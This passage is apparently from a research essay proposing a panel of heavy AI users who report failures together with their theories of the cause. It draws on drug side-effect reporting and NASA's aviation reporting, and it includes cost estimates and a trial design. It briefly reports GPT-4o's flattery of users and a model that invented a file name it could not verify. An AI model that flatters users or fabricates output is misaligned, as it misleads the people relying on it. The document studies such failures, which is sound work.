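| SB 53 reports | Briefly | Not required | Not required | No |
| EU complaints | As evidence of a breach | Not required | Depends on the complaint | No |
| User-driven audits | Yes | Yes, as hypotheses to test | Often | No |
| MonitrLLM | Yes | Only if the user volunteers it | Mostly, in the transcript | No, only reported chats |

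Most of these channels record what went wrong but not the user's theory of why. Forums and user-driven audits are the main exceptions. Elsewhere, users can often include an explanation in a comment or description, but nobody asks for one, and it tends to get lost when someone sorts the reports into categories.

Users' theories about failures and the data on how often those failures happen are also in different places. A researcher can read on a forum that chats go wrong after an hour, but needs the company's logs to find out how many hour-long chats go well. The company has those logs, but the users who explained the problem on a forum may never have mentioned it in the chat.

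Even a full transcript may not be enough to reproduce a failure. The Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A transcript without timestamps could have shown Claude repeating itself, but not the pause that triggered the bug.

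## Should safety research collect users' theories systematically?

Most reporting channels record a user's complaint but not the explanation that came with it. A systematic programme would ask a known group of heavy users, on a fixed schedule, what went wrong and what they think caused it. Researchers would then test the explanations. Because the group is known, they could also count the people who saw no failure, and asking everyone on a schedule would reach people who would never bother to complain.

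*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing proposal for AI. Anyone affected by a system could report a bad experience, and an organisation would look for patterns across the reports and act on them. Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI. The proposal doesn't require reporters to say what caused the problem, and it relies on people choosing to report.

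### What researchers could learn

Users' reports can give early warning of problems that nobody is measuring. In the Reddit forum that *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* tracked, posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or becoming attached to it began to rise soon after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The researchers' monitoring method could have detected the rise by October 2024, six months before the model's flattery became a scandal. However, they designed the method after the events, so it still needs to be tested on a new problem. OpenAI might not have noticed the problem from its own usage figures, since a company study found that only 1.9% of messages concerned companionship and social or emotional issues.

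Users also encounter conditions that testers don't think to create. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks depend on context and may become apparent only after release. The Claude Code bug triggered by an idle hour is a good example.

A theory can tell researchers what to change in a test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge an explanation by whether it predicts what a model will do when someone edits the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 gave the wrong range for the numbers a short program could produce. The proposed explanation was that the names of two inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. If so, renaming them should prevent the error. Gemma made the error in 26 of 30 attempts with the original names and in one with the names "a" and "b".

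An AI agent proposed and tested that explanation, but researchers can test a user's theory the same way. The agent's investigations cost about $1 to $2 each in model fees. They also show why a user's theory may need correcting. In another case, a model invented a file name because hidden instructions required it to reply with "NO other text", so it couldn't say that the file was missing. A user who couldn't see those instructions might have thought the model was lying.

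Finally, researchers could learn which false beliefs cause harm. *Six misconceptions about large language models* points out that risk taxonomies classify harms without diagnosing the folk theories that shape how people think about them. Someone who wrongly believes that an agent can't read certain files, for example, has no reason to complain. To find such beliefs, researchers have to ask people what they expect a system to do, even when it seems to be working.

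### What patients added to doctors' reports

Medicine has better evidence than AI research on whether reports from laypeople add anything to those from experts. Britain set up the Yellow Card Scheme in 1964, after the thalidomide disaster, so that doctors could report suspected side effects of drugs. In 1983 a working party considered letting patients report too, but decided they should tell their doctors instead. The scheme opened to patients in October 2005. Each report contains a simple causal theory, because the reporter names a suspected drug.

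Avery, Anderson and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions*, examined the reports from the next two years. They looked for signals, which are pairs of a drug and a reaction that appear together unusually often. The basic measure is:

proportional reporting ratio = share of reports about this drug that mention the reaction / share of reports about all other drugs that mention it

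Suppose 6 of 100 reports about a drug mention tremor, compared with 200 of 10,000 reports about other drugs. The ratio is 6% / 2% = 3. Avery and colleagues adjusted this ratio for small numbers. They counted a drug and a reaction as a signal if the adjusted ratio was above 2, at least three reports mentioned both, and the lower end of the uncertainty range was at least 1.

This measure would suit AI failures because researchers can calculate it without knowing the total amount of use. They could compare how often "it forgot" appears in reports about one model version with how often it appears in reports about the others. But the ratio can't show how common a failure is, and a signal doesn't prove the suspected cause is the real one.

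| | Patients | Health professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 5,180 | 20,949 |
| Signals | 649 | 1,939 |
| Share of signals that concerned serious reactions | 28.5% | 48.0% |
| Median length of the description | 45 words | 15 words |
| Median delay before reporting | 104 days | 28 days |

The patients contributed mainly by reporting different things from the professionals. Only 136 signals appeared in both sets of reports. Of these, 56 would have emerged earlier from the patients' reports and 71 from the professionals', so the patients were not generally faster. The delay in the table is also uncertain, because it couldn't be calculated for more than 60% of the patients' reports.

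Pooling the two sets produced 508 signals that neither had produced alone, and 47 of these concerned serious reactions missing from the drug's official product information. It also removed 186 of the professionals' signals, including eight for serious, unlisted reactions. In the tremor example, if patients add 2,500 reports about other drugs and 200 of them mention tremor, the share for other drugs rises to 400 in 12,500, or 3.2%. The ratio then falls from 3 to about 1.9, which is too low to count as a signal. Hazell, Cornelius and colleagues, in *How do patients contribute to signal detection?*, therefore suggest analysing the two groups' reports both separately and together. The same would be sensible for reports from heavy users and professional testers.

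The 47 signals were leads, and some were probably false. For example, one of the 508 linked diazepam with muscle spasms, a condition doctors prescribe it to treat. The pooled set was also a quarter larger than the professionals' set, so another 5,000 reports from doctors might have produced some of the same signals.

Patients who reported drug reactions often included details that help test whether the drug was the cause. In a sample of 230 reports, 61% described a reaction that followed taking the drug, 26% one that improved when the patient stopped, and 7% one that returned when the patient started again. A programmer can provide similar evidence by reporting that an assistant used the right date format in a new chat, then got it wrong again in the old one.

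### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. The wording of approach instructions had already confused some crews at another airline, United. According to *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, United had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which didn't know what to do with the information.

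The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. Because the FAA also punishes pilots who break the rules, the pilots' union insisted that someone else receive the reports. NASA took on that job in 1976, and the FAA pays for it. The FAA also waives penalties for many accidental violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. About 42% of reports have nothing to do with breaking rules, so people also report for other reasons.

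According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify something. The staff, who include experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, remove anything that could identify the reporter, and they destroy the original report. If a report describes a hazard, they can send an alert to an organisation with the power to fix it. By the end of 2023 NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or one for every 278 reports.

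The main lesson for AI is to separate the organisation that receives the reports from the one they might harm. AI companies could pay for a scheme run by a university or public institute. Most users don't need immunity from a regulator, but they may fear losing an account or admitting to an employer that they used a chatbot. An independent recipient would not guarantee that problems get fixed. NASA has no authority to correct hazards either and relies on others to act on its alerts.

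### Objections to collecting theories

Many user reports would be useless. When Avery's team assessed whether drugs had caused the reported reactions, they found that some reports lacked dates or just listed symptoms. In one comparison, the assessors couldn't reach a verdict on 27% of patients' reports and 19% of professionals', so expertise doesn't remove the problem. They also judged that 18 of the 383 reports they examined were duplicates, concerning nine patients. A form that automatically records the date, the model version and the conversation would prevent many of these gaps, and a panel member's identification number would help reveal duplicates.

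Campaigns and fashions are harder to deal with. News coverage can prompt a wave of reports about one drug, and Dai and colleagues worry about review bombing, in which a crowd floods a site with hostile ratings. An online crowd can't flood a panel with fixed membership, but panel members read the same forums as everyone else and may start to see "nerfing" because others are talking about it. Researchers should therefore ask on the form whether members had already heard the explanation, and where. If a theory spreads through the panel after a popular post, the reports are good evidence of how beliefs spread, but each new one is weaker evidence of a fault.

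Volunteers may also differ from other users. Researchers can recruit to quotas. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) surveyed 299 American users, matched to the US population by age and sex, and asked them to explain their answers. But nobody has a reliable profile of heavy users on which to base quotas. A company could invite a random sample of its busiest accounts, which would be better than advertising on a forum, although people could still refuse. Joining a panel may also make people more observant, so its members could notice more failures than ordinary users would. The panel's results could not simply be scaled up to all users.

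Privacy conflicts with the need to reproduce failures. Ojewale and colleagues identified their participants by random codes, let them delete anything they had submitted, and told them not to submit sensitive conversations. These protections are reasonable, but the last one would exclude many conversations with AI companions, including those most likely to show a delusional spiral. Destroying the originals, as NASA does, would leave AI researchers with nothing to rerun. As a compromise, researchers could find the shortest invented conversation that produces the same failure, keep it, and delete the real one. This won't work for some failures, especially those that develop over weeks.

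Some members would ask a chatbot to write their reports, as some academic reviewers already seem to do. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites an analysis that flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews for a major AI conference as entirely AI-generated. A correct explanation of a bug is useful whoever wrote it, but a chatbot's explanation is poor evidence of what the user believes. The form could ask members to state their theory in a sentence or two before consulting an AI system, and ask separately whether they used one afterwards. Some people will ignore the instruction, so studies of beliefs should also include a few interviews.

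Companies control much of what researchers need, including hidden instructions, server records and old model versions. Dai and colleagues note that a company running its own scheme can investigate and repair a fault quickly but can also ignore or conceal the findings, while an outside organisation can publish them but knows little beyond what the reports contain. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla used volunteers' reports to show that a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching came from YouTube's recommendation system. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed the system as a result. Outside projects also tend to run out of money. A panel can count its own members' sessions without a company's permission, but to get information that only companies hold, it would need them to agree in advance to answer questions about confirmed faults.

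The most serious objection is that a panel could draw attention away from failures users can't see. Frequent, vivid complaints about forgetting might lead researchers to give a hidden bias lower priority, and collecting more reports wouldn't correct this because users can't report what they don't notice. Researchers should therefore fund random audits separately and never use the number of reports to rank failures by importance. Panel members could help by letting researchers examine a random selection of their sessions.

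### The cost of finding one new fault

Whether a panel is worth the effort depends heavily on how many reports reveal something new. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 reports (2%) each reveal a different new fault. A quick filter keeps 80% of those and 10% of the other 980, which leaves 16 + 98 = 114 reports. At two hours each, checking them takes 228 hours, or about 14 hours per new fault found.

For a different base rate *b*, the share of reports that reveal a new fault, the calculation is:

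hours per fault = 2 × (0.8*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*)) / 0.8*b*

| Reports that reveal a new fault | Reports to check | Faults found | Hours per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 101 | 0.8 | 252 |
| 0.36% | 103 | 2.9 | 71 |
| 1% | 107 | 8 | 27 |
| 2% | 114 | 16 | 14 |
| 5% | 135 | 40 | 7 |

The number of reports to check hardly changes, because nearly all of them are false leads. The number of faults changes a great deal.

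Nobody knows what share of AI reports would reveal a new fault, and 2% may be too high. NASA's alerts amount to 0.36% of its reports, and Avery and colleagues' 47 serious, unlisted signals amount to 0.9% of the patients' reports. Neither figure is directly comparable, since NASA sends alerts only about certain hazards and each drug signal draws on several reports. If AI reports were similar, each new fault would take roughly 30 to 70 hours to find. That is little time to spend on something like the Claude Code bug, which lasted two weeks, but a lot to spend on an occasional date in the wrong format.

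A better filter would save time, mostly by rejecting more false leads. At a base rate of 2%, keeping 5% of the ordinary reports instead of 10% would reduce the time per fault found from 14 hours to about 8. Catching every real fault would reduce it only to about 12. Checking all 1,000 reports without a filter would find the four faults the filter misses, but would take 100 hours per fault found.

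The calculation counts each useful report as a different fault, so duplicates increase the time needed to find each one. If four people report each fault, the 20 useful reports contain only five faults, and each takes about 46 hours to find. Merging the duplicates first reduces this only to about 41 hours, because researchers still have to check the false leads. But the filter would rarely discard all four reports of the same fault, so researchers would be less likely to miss it.

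### A trial of the idea

The evidence justifies a trial of collecting users' theories systematically, but not yet a permanent scheme. The trial should test whether an AI user's theory is more useful to a researcher than the complaint alone, because patients' reports show only that laypeople can add information to experts' reports.

The panel could begin with 100 heavy users, including programmers, writers, researchers and people who use AI companions. Each would complete a short form every week, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Ojewale and colleagues' students submitted about four reports a week, so this should be manageable. The researchers would pay members for completing the form, not for finding faults, because a bounty would encourage them to report doubtful faults. If every member had one failure to report each week, the panel would produce 1,000 reports in ten weeks, but in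 practice it would take longer.

The form would have separate fields:

| Field | The programmer's answer |
|---|---|
| Symptom | The assistant put the day first after we had agreed to put the year first |
| Suspected cause | The chat was too long, so it forgot |
| Confidence in the cause | 80% |
| Prediction | The same request will work if the chat is much shorter |
| Source of the theory | A forum post last month |
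| Use since the last report | 14 sessions, two with this failure |

The software would fill in the rest of the form. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), which proposes reviews of AI failures in hospitals, notes that ordinary safety reports are not usually set up to preserve details such as inputs, outputs, the user's role and the model version. The form should also include timestamps. To stay short, it could show only the questions relevant to each type of failure, as the reporting system in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does.

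The prediction has to be recorded before anyone runs a test, or almost any result could be made to fit the theory. Researchers would then try to reproduce the failure in the product and on frozen reference models. This would help them distinguish model faults from harness faults and from changes in the panel's own standards.

For the date format, the researchers might run three versions of the conversation 30 times each. Suppose the original fails 24 times, a version that drops irrelevant passages but keeps both date formats fails 22 times, and a version of the original length without the old day-first examples fails three times. The programmer's prediction would be wrong, and interference from the old format would explain the failures much better than length. The report would still be valuable because it described a real failure precisely enough for someone to find the cause.

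Karvonen and colleagues' cut-offs would be a reasonable way to score predictions. They count a claimed cause as true if changing it moves the failure rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the rate moves by 15 points or less. Results in between would stay undecided. This gap is useful because, with 30 runs of each version, chance alone typically moves the difference by up to 13 points. The scores would also show whether members' confidence is well calibrated, meaning that theories they hold with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

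The researchers should publish every theory they test, including those that fail. Otherwise people will remember the lucky guesses, as they do with forum posts. Lee cites a psychology comparison that shows how much selection can matter. Positive results appeared in 96% of 152 ordinary papers, but in only 44% of 71 papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome. Lee also warns that a large number of low-effort failure reports could be worse than none, and distinguishes a flawed experiment from a sound one that finds no effect. A list of failed theories should make the same distinction, since a theory may fail only because the researchers couldn't recreate the user's setup.

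Members should see the results too, preferably after the trial ends. In Avery and colleagues' survey of people who had submitted Yellow Cards, 61% wanted feedback on their report. But if members learned during the trial that length was rarely the cause, they would stop offering that theory, and the panel would no longer resemble other heavy users.

### What result would show that it isn't worth the cost?

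To test whether users' theories help, researchers could randomly divide failures they have reproduced between two groups of investigators. One group would receive the users' complete reports, and the other would receive them with the suspected causes and predictions removed. Both would have the same amount of time to find the cause of each failure. If investigators normally succeed in 40% of cases, about 95 failures in each group would be enough to detect an increase to 60%.

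If the theories misled investigators or made no difference, a simpler form that recorded only symptoms would be enough for diagnosis. Researchers might still survey users' beliefs occasionally to find the ones that lead people to leak data or trust false answers, but they wouldn't need weekly reports for that.

The panel as a whole also has to justify its cost against cheaper methods. Karvonen and colleagues' system already finds odd behaviour by screening a model's replies to thousands of real prompts, without relying on complaints. It would probably miss faults that depend on an app's memory or an hour of inactivity, so a panel would be most useful for finding those. If random audits and automated searches found the same faults sooner, or found more new ones for the same money, the panel should close.

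One trial could be enough to make that decision. If the filter were as good as the one in the calculation and 1,000 reports still led to no new faults, the true base rate would probably be below 0.4%. Finding each fault would then take more than 60 hours of checking, not counting recruiting and paying the panel.
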